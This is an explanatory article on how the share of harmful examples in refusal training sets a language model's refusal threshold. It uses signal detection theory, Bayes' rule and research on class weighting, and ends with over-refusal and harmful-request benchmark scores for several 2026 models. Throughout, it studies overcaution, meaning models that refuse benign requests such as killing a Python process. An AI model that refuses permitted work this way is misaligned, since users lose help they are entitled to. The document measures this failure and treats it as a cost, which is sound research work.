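# How the harmful-to-benign mix in refusal training sets a model's refusal threshold

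## Refusal as a detection decision

Refusal training is any fine-tuning stage after pretraining that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. The data contain both harmful requests and benign ones, which the model should answer. Some of the benign ones only look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The proportions of these kinds of request, called the training mix here, affect how readily the finished model refuses any request. Describing that effect requires measuring both how well refusals separate harmful from benign requests and how harmful a request must seem before the model refuses it. Calling a model "cautious" does not distinguish between the two. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, provides both measurements.

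### How models learn to refuse

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. People, or another model, write a reply to each request in a collection, such as a refusal for a request to build a working bomb or a recipe for a request about soup. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the written reply more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a request x and an example reply y, training minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), the sum of the negative log-probabilities of each token given the request and the tokens before it. This formula has no term for harm, so the model learns whatever in the data predicts a refusal, including how often refusals occur.

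In preference-based training, the model writes two replies to the same request, and a human or machine rater marks the better one, usually the refusal if the request is harmful and the full answer if it is benign. A second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred reply higher, typically by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and the logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the language model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring replies more likely. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, describes safety training as having moved from keyword filters to this method, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, and to constitutional AI, in which a model judges replies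 against written principles. How readily the trained model refuses depends on which requests the raters saw and which replies they preferred, and nobody has to specify it directly.

### Four outcomes and two rates

If every request is either harmful or benign and every reply is either a refusal or an answer, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Correct refusal (hit) | Harmful compliance (miss) |
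| **Benign request** | False refusal (false alarm) | Correct answer (correct rejection) |

The terms in brackets come from signal detection textbooks, which assume an observer who says "yes" or "no" to the presence of a signal. Here the signal is harm and "yes" means refusing, so a "correct rejection" is, confusingly, an ordinary helpful answer.

Two rates are enough to describe the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests the model refuses. The false refusal rate, F, is the share of benign requests it refuses. The rate of harmful compliance is then 1 − H, and the rate of correct answers is 1 − F.

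Neither the refusal rate on harmful requests nor the rate on benign requests is enough alone. Suppose a developer retrains a model and its refusals of harmful requests rise from 80% to 95%. The model may now recognise disguised requests that it used to miss, or it may have become quicker to refuse in general. In the second case, refusals of benign requests will also have risen, but a test with only harmful requests can't reveal this. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) make this argument in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* and borrow the remedy from psychology. Pooling both kinds of request into one overall refusal rate doesn't help either, because that rate rises whether the extra refusals are correct or false.

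### Signal detection theory

*Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* (Anderson, 2015) traces the theory to radar researchers in the early 1950s and notes how quickly cognitive scientists adapted it to human decisions. It fit naturally into psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensation. A listener who reports more faint tones than another may have sharper hearing, or may be readier to say "yes". David Green and John Swets set out a way to tell these apart in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. Stanislaw and Todorov published a practical guide to the arithmetic, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, in 1999. By then, Green and Swets's book had more than 2,000 citations in the social sciences, yet fewer than half of the studies that could have used the theory did so.

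Confusing how well people detect something with how readily they report it has caused practical problems. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This is usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty, so remedies aimed at failing perception would not work. In the 1940s, radiologists were disturbed to find that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers then discovered that the doctors disagreed partly because they required different amounts of evidence.

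Signal detection theory assumes that each case gives the observer evidence that can be expressed as a single number, and that the observer says "yes" whenever this number exceeds a fixed criterion. Applied to refusal, the number is how harmful a request appears to the model, and "yes" means refusing. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the two groups overlap because some harmful requests look benign and some benign ones look harmful. The theory can be applied without assuming that a language model literally computes such a score. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), which applies the theory to factual questions, describes the mapping as functional, not literal, and the same interpretation suits refusal.

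In the standard version both groups of scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Set the mean for benign requests at 0 and the spread at 1, put the mean for harmful requests at d', and let the model refuse whenever the score exceeds k. Write Φ for the function that gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a point, and z for its inverse. The share of benign requests above the bar is F = Φ(−k), so z(F) = −k. The share of harmful requests above it is H = Φ(d' − k), so z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k:

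d' = z(H) − z(F)

This is discriminability, the distance between the two groups in units of their spread. A value of 0 means that refusals are unrelated to harm. The position of the bar, measured from the midpoint between the two means, is k − d'/2, which works out to

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

This second quantity is the criterion, or refusal threshold. At c = 0 the threshold is exactly halfway between the harmful and benign distributions. A lower c means more refusals of both harmful and benign requests, and a higher c means fewer. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses this.) *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the same two formulas to study when language models act, follows the usual convention of calling a positive c "conservative". Under that convention a conservative model seldom refuses, whereas most people who discuss AI safety would use the word for a model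 that refuses often.

Rearranging the first formula gives the ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a phrase left over from radar), the set of all pairs of F and H that one detector can reach as its bar moves:

H = Φ(z(F) + d')

A practical difficulty arises when a model refuses every harmful request in a test, or no benign one, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual repair is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before dividing:

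H = (harmful requests refused + 0.5) / (harmful requests + 1)

and likewise for F. Stanislaw and Todorov report that its advocates recommend applying it always, and not only to the extreme cases. It keeps the numbers finite, but at the extremes they then depend on the size of the test. A model that refuses 100 harmful requests out of 100 gets z(H) = 2.58, and one that refuses 1,000 out of 1,000 gets 3.29. Very high values of d' from small tests deserve little trust.

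### A worked example

Take three models.

| Model | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.645 | −0.842 | 2.49 | −0.40 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.842 | −1.645 | 2.49 | +0.40 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.645 | −1.645 | 3.29 | 0.00 |

Given 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign requests, model A answers 50 of the harmful ones and refuses 200 of the benign ones. Model B answers 200 harmful requests and refuses 50 benign ones. The two models distinguish harmful from benign requests equally well and differ only in their refusal thresholds, but A looks much safer when tested only on harmful requests, and B looks much more sensible when tested only on benign ones. Someone who prefers A is judging that answering a harmful request is worse than refusing a benign one. Model C is better than both because it makes 100 errors instead of 250, an improvement that A and B could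 not achieve by changing their thresholds.

The overall refusal rates on these 2,000 requests are 57.5% for A, 50% for C and 42.5% for B, so ranking by refusal rate puts C, the best model, in the middle. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when it tested 19 real frontier models on biology prompts at several levels of risk. Grok 4.20 separated the levels best but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. The paper measured separation with Youden's J, which is H − F. J is a much better measure than the refusal rate, but it also changes with the refusal threshold. A and B lie on the same curve, and both have a J of 0.75. On that curve, J falls to 0.55 at a false refusal rate of 1%, where the hit rate is 56%, and to 0.49 at a false refusal rate of 50%, where the hit rate is above 99%, while d' stays at 2.49 throughout.

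Accuracy alone is also misleading. Gondil asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then checked the predictions in a fresh conversation. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher d' than GPT-5.2 (3.29 against 2.40) but predicted less accurately (80.0% against 88.9%). Its criterion was −0.86, so it predicted refusal far too often.

Actual refusals can also show a shift in the threshold with almost no change in discriminability. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, sent Gemma-3-12B the same requests with and without a blank white picture attached. The picture raised refusals of harmful requests from 76.9% to 92.5%, which would look like a safety improvement on its own, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 4.5% to 15.6%. Discriminability (d') barely changed, from 2.42 to 2.44, while c fell from +0.48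 to −0.21. If a change in the training mix acts on the threshold in this way, H and F will move together while d' stays roughly the same.

### Limits of the picture

d' and c separate cleanly only if the two groups of scores have equal spread. If they don't, moving the bar changes the computed d' even though the overlap between the groups stays the same. One pair of H and F isn't enough to test this assumption. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that the test needs graded responses, which give several points on the curve. If the spreads are equal, plotting z(H) against z(F) should give a line with slope 1. Cacioli ran this test on three small language models answering factual questions and found slopes from 0.52 to 0.84. Those slopes came from confidence in trivia answers, so they don't establish whether the assumption holds for refusal, but they are a reason for caution. With a slope of 0.6,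 a model that started at B's H and F and lowered its bar until F reached 0.20 would have an H of 0.91. Its computed d' would fall from 2.49 to 2.17 even though it could still tell harmful from benign requests equally well. A small change in d' alongside a large change in c is therefore weak evidence that discrimination has changed.

The value of d' also depends on both the model and the set of requests. Almost any safety-trained model will score well when the benign requests are plainly innocent, but the same model will score worse when they mention poison or killing. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore caution against comparing absolute values across different sets. They add that their d' describes refusal behaviour, which need not match a model's ability to recognise harm.

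Measurements of refusal also depend on what counts as one. Models often do something between refusing and complying, such as explaining the general chemistry but withholding the quantities, or asking what the information is for. Gupta and Tanwisuth count clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals in their detection analysis. This choice is defensible but has a large effect, since about a third of the replies in their experiment were clarifications and only 14% to 18% were refusals. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 frontier models hedged but partly helped on the riskiest prompts, which a two-way count cannot capture. When Gondil stopped counting partial refusals as refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped from 88.9% to 56.8% and Llama, at 79.7%, overtook it. Careful human reading does not fully solve this problem. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language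 Models* (2025) reports only 48.57% agreement between annotators on which replies were partial refusals.

Some refusals come from systems outside the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the model's own written refusals from those caused by a classifier that blocks requests beforehand or a filter that removes replies afterwards. On one set of harmless but risky-sounding requests, the classifier blocked 17.4% of those sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself declined another 6.2%. Changing the model's training mix therefore could not have prevented roughly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal.

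The hardest limitation to fix is that the label "harmful" reflects a policy rather than a measurement. Weidener and colleagues assign prompts to their top risk level by rule, for instance if the target protein has a toxin keyword in a public database or comes from an organism on the US government's list of select agents. One such prompt asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin. That protein could be the start of an antidote, so reasonable people will disagree about whether a refusal is a hit or a false alarm. Such cases are not rare. In the pool of 7,664 prompts behind *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 1,149 are in a separate "controversial" class between benign and harmful.

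Where an evaluator draws the line between harmful and benign requests can greatly change a model's measured error rates. Gondil graded requests on five levels of harm, and models refused 0.3% of those at level 3 ("borderline") and 57% of those at level 4 ("likely harmful"). If level 4 counts as harmful, 43% of the replies to it are harmful compliance, whereas if it counts as benign, 57% are false refusals. The same replies would therefore give different values of H, F, d' and c under the two labellings.

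## Why the class mix should move the threshold

A model that can't tell harmful requests from benign ones at all can still learn how often refusals occur in its training data. If a quarter of the example replies are refusals, it minimises its loss by giving refusal a probability of a quarter on every request. Once the model also learns to recognise harm, its predictions combine this base rate with the evidence in each request. Bayes' rule describes exactly how the two combine, and so predicts how far a given training mix should move c.

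### From training proportions to a threshold

Consider a plain classifier that reads a request x and outputs p, its probability for the label "refuse". Every harmful training request carries that label and every benign one carries the label "answer". Suppose that some training requests look alike to the classifier, and that a share q of them carry the label "refuse". Their average cross-entropy loss, the same loss that supervised fine-tuning applies to tokens, is

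−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This loss is smallest at p = q, when the classifier's output equals the frequency of refusals among similar training requests. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2021) relies on this property when it treats the outputs of a network trained with cross-entropy as an estimate of P(label | x).

Bayes' rule separates that frequency into two factors:

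P(harmful | x) / P(benign | x) = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | benign)] × [P(harmful) / P(benign)]

or, in logarithms,

log posterior odds = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

The likelihood ratio compares how often a request like x appears among harmful requests with how often it appears among benign ones. Adding more requests of either class doesn't change it, as long as each class keeps the same kinds of request. The prior odds depend only on the training mix. Their logarithm is 0 for a mix that is 50% harmful and ln 9, about 2.2, for one that is 90% harmful. This offset is the same for every request, so changing it moves the point at which p passes one half but doesn't change the order of requests from least to most suspicious. The ROC curve and d' therefore stay the same.

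To turn the offset into a value of c, take the two normal distributions of the previous section, with means 0 and d'. At a score s, the log likelihood ratio is d' × (s − d'/2), which is d' times the distance of the score from the midpoint. The classifier refuses when the log posterior odds exceed 0, and this happens when that distance exceeds

c = ln [P(benign) / P(harmful)] / d'

Some relatively simple classifiers come close to this ideal. In simulations of logistic regression, *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) found that reweighting the classes barely changed the direction that separates them and mainly shifted the intercept, the constant added to every score. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) tested TabPFN, a neural network that classifies the rows of a table after reading some labelled examples.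 On one dataset, TabPFN received 500 examples, of which 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% were positive. Each time, the cut-off on p that gave the best average accuracy over the two classes was roughly equal to the share of positives. This is the expected cut-off if the network's scores include the whole offset, because p exceeds the share of positives exactly when the likelihood ratio exceeds 1.

### Adding the costs of errors

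A cut-off at p = ½ treats both errors as equally bad. If they aren't, the model should refuse whenever answering has the higher expected cost, that is, when P(harmful | x) × (cost of harmful compliance) exceeds P(benign | x) × (cost of a false refusal). Rearranging gives a cut-off on the likelihood ratio:

β = [P(benign) / P(harmful)] × [cost of a false refusal / cost of harmful compliance]

and, by the same step as before, c = ln β / d'.

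*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) derives the same result for human observers. There, each "cost" is the difference in value between the right and wrong responses to one kind of case, and the formula works only if both differences are positive. If a developer considered refusing a benign request no worse than answering it, β would be zero, the threshold would be infinitely low, and the best policy would be to refuse everything.

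The table applies the formula to a model with d' = 2.5. The values of c, H and F assume that harmful compliance and false refusal are equally bad. The last column assumes that 1% of real traffic is harmful, and shows how bad harmful compliance would have to be, relative to a false refusal, for that row's threshold to be the best one.

| Harmful share of the training mix | c | H | F | Cost ratio that would justify this threshold at a 1% base rate |
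|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1.84 | 0.28 | 0.001 | 1 to 1 |
| 10% | +0.88 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 11 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 99 to 1 |
| 90% | −0.88 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 891 to 1 |

In the top row, where both kinds of error count equally and 1% of requests are harmful, the best threshold lets through 72% of harmful requests because that minimizes total errors. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful. At c = 1.84, the model answers about 72 of these and refuses about 10 benign requests, making 82 errors. At c = 0, it answers only 11 harmful requests but refuses about 1,046 benign ones. Many people would prefer the second model, which means they think harmful compliance is much worse than a false refusal. If it is 99 times worse, this offsets the 99 benign requests for every harmful one, and c = 0 is the best threshold.

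The training mix therefore implicitly sets how much worse it is to answer a harmful request than to refuse a benign one, whether or not anybody intended it to. A developer who trains on equal numbers of harmful and benign requests and then serves traffic that is 1% harmful has implicitly treated the first error as 99 times as bad as the second. Moving to a training mix that is 90% harmful raises that ratio ninefold. Probably no single ratio is right, since an insulting limerick does far less damage than a working nerve agent, but a plain refuse-or-answer label gives the model no information about that difference.

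### Which requests change sides

The offset is the same for every request, but most replies don't depend on it. Raising the harmful share of the mix from 50% to 90% multiplies the posterior odds by nine. A request that is equally typical of both classes goes from a 50% probability of refusal to 90%. A request three times as typical of benign requests goes from 25% to 75%, so the model now refuses it. But for a question about soup that is a thousand times as typical of benign requests, the probability only rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, and the model still answers. Raising the harmful share from 10% to 90% changes the reply only for requests with a likelihood ratio between 1/9 and 9. At d' = 2.5, about a third of the requests in each class fall in this range.

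Weaker discriminability makes the band wider. The formula for c has d' in the denominator because each step along the score axis gives less evidence when the two groups overlap more, so the score has to move further to outweigh the same prior odds. When the harmful share drops from 50% to 10%, the hit rate falls only from 0.98 to 0.93 at d' = 4, but at d' = 1 it falls from 0.69 to 0.04, and the model almost stops refusing. As d' approaches zero, the base rate is the only information left, and the best classifier gives the majority answer every time. The same arithmetic suggests that a change of mix may greatly raise false refusals of borderline benign requests while hardly affecting results on a test that uses plainly innocent ones.

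### Networks that fit all their training data

The derivation requires some overlap, meaning training requests that look alike to the model but carry different labels. A large neural network can often fit every training example correctly, which leaves no overlapping requests whose classification depends on the prior odds. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed that this matters in practice by training networks with class weights, which multiply the loss on all examples of one class. In the derivation above, giving the harmful half of a balanced set a weight of nine is equivalent to using a mix that is 90% harmful.

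Byrd and Lipton's main experiment used 10,000 images, half of cats and half of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of dogs to 256:1 in favour of cats. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) the effect had disappeared. For each of 17 weightings, they trained networks from nine random starts and took a majority vote. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on a test image's label. Agreement among networks that differed only in their random start was 78%. Flipping 5% of the training labels didn't bring the effect back, because the network memorised the wrong labels too.

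Earlier theory about linear classifiers suggests why. Once a classifier puts every training example on the correct side, it can reduce the loss further just by scaling up its scores. The examples nearest the boundary then come to dominate the loss, and the boundary drifts to the position that keeps it as far as possible from both classes. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights in the loss. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave formal results on how weights affect deep networks.

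Early stopping and L2 regularisation, both common in training, preserve some of the effect of class weights. Early stopping does this because the class weights matter most before the network has settled. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, does it by stopping the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not preserve the effect. Byrd and Lipton found it unsatisfactory that a class weight's influence depends on the L2 penalty, which people choose for quite different reasons.

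The training mix can still affect large networks. Byrd and Lipton also removed images of one class from the training set, which shifted predictions towards the class that remained in the majority. Reweighting the loss did not undo the shift. Adding or dropping distinct requests in a refusal mix is a similar change, because new requests occupy new positions and can move the boundary. Showing the same harmful requests more often is closer to a class weight, and its effect may fade with long training.

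Refusal training is also usually short. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. People typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Weights should therefore still matter in runs of ordinary length, as they did in *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal* (2026). Removing class weights when fine-tuning a model to classify polarising English text lowered its score from 0.80 to 0.72 on a scale that counts all classes equally, as its predictions collapsed towards the majority class.

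The size of the shift is harder to predict than its direction. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the class proportions implicit in a trained network's predictions can differ from those in its training data, and recommends estimating them from the predictions. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), which retrains only the last layer of image classifiers, found that the best class weight depended on the number of training samples as well as the class ratio. The values of c in the table are best read as describing an ideal learner that knows its training distribution perfectly.

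### When the decision is a piece of text

A language model writes its refusals instead of choosing a label, so its probability of refusing is the total probability of all the refusals it might write. In many models, the opening words largely determine whether the response is a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues with finding that safety-trained models differ from their pretrained versions almost exclusively in the first few output tokens, and *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) treats the first token of a refusal, or in variants the first two or four, as its trigger. If all the refusals in the training data open with an apology and none of the answers do, predicting the first token is nearly the same problem as choosing a label, and the offset appears in that prediction.

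The way the training code averages the loss can change the effective mix. Suppose that refusals are 20 tokens long and answers are 400. If every token in the dataset counts equally, the first token of a refusal has the same weight as the first token of an answer, and the harmful share of the mix is unchanged. If the code averages within each reply before averaging over replies, the first token of a refusal has 20 times the weight of the first token of an answer. A mix that is 10% harmful then acts on the first token like one that is 69% harmful, at least until the effect of the weighting begins to fade as Byrd and Lipton describe. Two developers with identical data could get quite different thresholds just because their code averages the loss differently.

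Some models do not decide whether to refuse in their first words. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* measured refusal rates both by searching for standard refusal openings and by having judges assess the whole reply. For GPT-5 mini, the search gave 32.8% and the judges 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which tends to open its refusals conversationally, the search gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. The method in *ShallowDefend* trains a model to assess the request in writing before deciding, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment. In such a model, the class proportions could influence many tokens, so their effect can no longer be described as one offset at one position.

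Sampling during generation also makes the cut-off less sharp. A model that always picks the most probable token behaves roughly like the classifier with its cut-off at one half, but one that samples tokens according to their probabilities will refuse a request with p = 0.1 about one time in ten. The training mix still raises or lowers p, but with sampling, requests far from the boundary also produce some errors, and the same request can be refused on one attempt and answered on another.

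A larger complication is that, before refusal training begins, the model has already learned from pretraining text, and perhaps from earlier fine-tuning, how often various requests are refused. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, distinguish the known prior of a classifier trained on a task, which is the class proportions of its training data, from the implicit prior of a model that hasn't been trained on the task. They estimate the implicit prior by averaging the model's predictions over a sample of cases. For the models they tested, it came within 3.3 percentage points of the true proportions on one dataset of user intents but was off by 23 to 27 points on a dataset of hate speech (measured as the share of probability that would have to move between classes). Fine-tuning on a new mix has to shift the model's existing prior,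 and a short run may shift it only partway, so the same mix could leave two models with different thresholds.

Fine-tuning may change how strongly a model responds to base rates. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, told language models what proportion of texts were AI-written before asking them to judge a text's authorship. Pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned adjusted their log-odds by less than the change in the stated prior warranted, and most of the fine-tuned versions adjusted by more. Laubrock stated the base rate in the prompt, and a model may well handle that differently from a base rate absorbed in training. Still, the result shows that language models do not always follow Bayes' rule closely, even when told the base rate.

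The derivation also predicts that only c should move, which is its least secure part when applied to a language model. Bayes' rule treats each group of similar requests separately, but a training step on one request changes the model's replies to others. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this effect using a refusal margin, the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a helpful reply to the same request. They proved that a small step on harmful examples raises the margin of a borderline benign request if, roughly, the step is more similar to one that would teach the model to refuse that request than to one that would teach it to answer. Their measurements on Llama-2-7B-Chat showed this pattern, while steps for ordinary benign requests bore little resemblance to those for harmful ones. Extra harmful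 examples would then push borderline benign requests towards refusal more than ordinary ones, rather than shifting all requests by the same amount as the formula predicts.

Labelled data can also improve discrimination. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* compared two ways of training four models to judge whether using a tool was wise. One method trained each model to imitate a copy of itself whose internal activity the researchers had pushed towards "yes". This moved the threshold with no significant change in sensitivity. The other method, training on correct labels, raised sensitivity in all four models. It also brought their thresholds close to neutral, where before all four had been too reluctant to say "yes". The main training questions had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, so a threshold near neutral is about what the formula predicts. But the labels also taught the models the rule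 for when to use a tool, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the balance. Any refusal experiment that changes the mix by adding new data has the same problem.

### The prevalence effect in people

Human observers also adjust to how often a target appears. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. When they cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This low-prevalence effect is a concern in cancer screening and airport security, where targets are very rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and security officers are also susceptible to it.

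The formula for c roughly predicts the size of the effect. An observer with a neutral threshold, a 7% miss rate and a 7% false-alarm rate has a d' of about 2.95. If that observer adopted the threshold that maximizes accuracy at 1% prevalence, the miss rate would rise to 53%. The people in the experiment shifted in the predicted direction but by much less, perhaps because they considered a miss worse than a false alarm or never fully believed how rare the targets were.

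*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence raised the criterion by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, while the average change in sensitivity was 0.13, not significantly different from zero. Larger differences in prevalence went with larger shifts in the criterion. Small studies tended to report bigger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results, and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. The average shift is therefore probably too high, but only a very large bias could produce a shift of this size if there were no real effect.

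Some of the extra misses have causes with no obvious counterpart in a language model. A leading account of the effect includes both how much evidence people require to call something a target and a quitting threshold, which is how long they are willing to search before giving up. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions a motor habit: people get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it too soon. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that searchers disengage from the task when targets are rare. Misses from these causes may raise the measured criterion, but they don't show that people have changed how much evidence they require.

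Studies with feedback are a closer parallel to training, because supervised fine-tuning pairs every request with its correct reply. Caruso and colleagues found considerably larger shifts in studies where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Such feedback lets people learn how rare targets really are. In some categorisation tasks without it, people even shifted the other way and started to accept weaker examples as targets became rare.

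## Benchmarks and trade-off curves for refusal errors

Testing whether a training mix moves a language model's threshold, as rarity moves a person's, requires estimating both H and F from a set of harmful requests and a set of benign ones. Researchers have published many of each, and the choice of set can greatly affect the estimates. In August 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 1.6% of the benign requests in one well-known set and 45.2% of those in another.

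### How researchers built the test sets

XSTest, from 2023, was the first set made to measure over-refusal. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts by hand in ten categories, including one for violent words used in a harmless sense, such as killing a Python process. They added 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording, so a model that reacts only to vocabulary will do badly on either the safe or the unsafe prompts. OKTest followed in 2024 with 350 more prompts that sound harmful but aren't. CoCoNot covers reasons for not complying other than safety, such as a request that is incomplete or has no definite answer, and includes similar requests that a model should answer.

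Later sets are larger because language models wrote the prompts. PHTest has 3,260 prompts like "how to kill a mosquito", including the "controversial" ones mentioned earlier. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts in ten categories. Models answer most of them, so OR-Bench also includes OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a subset of about 1,300 prompts that models often rejected.

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a more elaborate procedure. A language model first extracted people, places, objects and concepts from known toxic prompts and linked them in a graph. A second model, the generator, used the graph to write a request that sounded dangerous but was harmless, while a discriminator model judged whether it was unsafe. The request was then kept only if at least one model in a separate pool refused it. A final model checked that the request was benign, and if it wasn't, the generator tried again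 using the feedback. Human annotators chose about 1,100 prompts in 44 categories for the test set, FalseReject-Test. They kept prompts that seemed sensitive but that a model could answer safely given enough context. This standard of "benign" is weaker than XSTest's, so some refusals on FalseReject-Test are easier to defend.

Choosing prompts because models refuse them makes the false refusal rate, F, high by design. When Zhang and colleagues ran several sets on the same group of models, the average refusal rate was 40.5% on FalseReject and 6.2% on the full OR-Bench. Neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user meets a false refusal. The selection also disadvantages the models whose mistaken refusals determined which prompts were included, and any models that resemble them.

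For harmful requests, SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts spread evenly over 44 categories and 20 ways of rewriting them, including changes of dialect and format. HarmBench lists 510 harmful behaviours and was made to compare automated attacks. Studies of refusal often send its requests undisguised, which is an easier test than the intended one. StrongREJECT has 313 harmful prompts. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on similar topics, which makes it unusually convenient for estimating H and F together.

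### Scores in August 2026

For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Til Jordan sent prompts from nine of these sets (all but SORRY-Bench) to six production models, once each, along with prompts from EVOREFUSE, another set of harmless requests that sound malicious. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one. The table gives refusals as percentages of each set. For Claude Opus 5, it separates the prompts that Anthropic's classifier blocked from those that the model declined in writing.

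| Test set (prompts) | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 sol | Gemini 3 Flash | Opus 5, written | Opus 5, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | | | | | | | |
| XSTest (250) | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| OKTest (300) | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| CoCoNot (149) | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| PHTest (2,027) | 5.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
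| JailbreakBench (100) | 9.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| EVOREFUSE (582) | 11.9 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 10.1 |
| OR-Bench-Hard (1,319) | 32.8 | 25.9 | 19.3 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 17.4 |
| FalseReject (1,187) | 45.2 | 36.7 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 15.2 | 15.7 | 13.0 |
| **Controversial** | | | | | | | |
| PHTest (1,149) | 20.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 12.4 |
| **Harmful** | | | | | | | |
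| JailbreakBench (97) | 95.9 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 70.1 | 82.5 | 71.1 | 18.6 |
| HarmBench (191) | 98.4 | 94.2 | 91.6 | 71.2 | 82.2 | 59.7 | 34.6 |
| StrongREJECT (313) | 97.8 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 82.1 | 94.9 | 80.8 | 16.3 |

These models now score almost the same on XSTest, OKTest and CoCoNot. On XSTest, written refusals range from one to seven out of 250 prompts. These sets are therefore poorly suited to studying the training mix. If a new mix lowered Haiku 4.5's threshold by 0.3 standard deviations, F on XSTest would rise from 1.6% to 3.3%, or four more prompts, which could easily be chance. On FalseReject, F would rise from 45% to 57%, or about 140 more prompts.

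Hit rates also vary by subject, which a single H for "harmful requests" would hide. Haiku 4.5 has the highest hit rate in the table on all three harmful sets, but it refused only 41.1% of the high-risk biology prompts in *BioTIER* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of them and Opus 4.7 refused 95.5%. *BioTIER* attributes the gap to extra protections that Anthropic applies to its most capable models.

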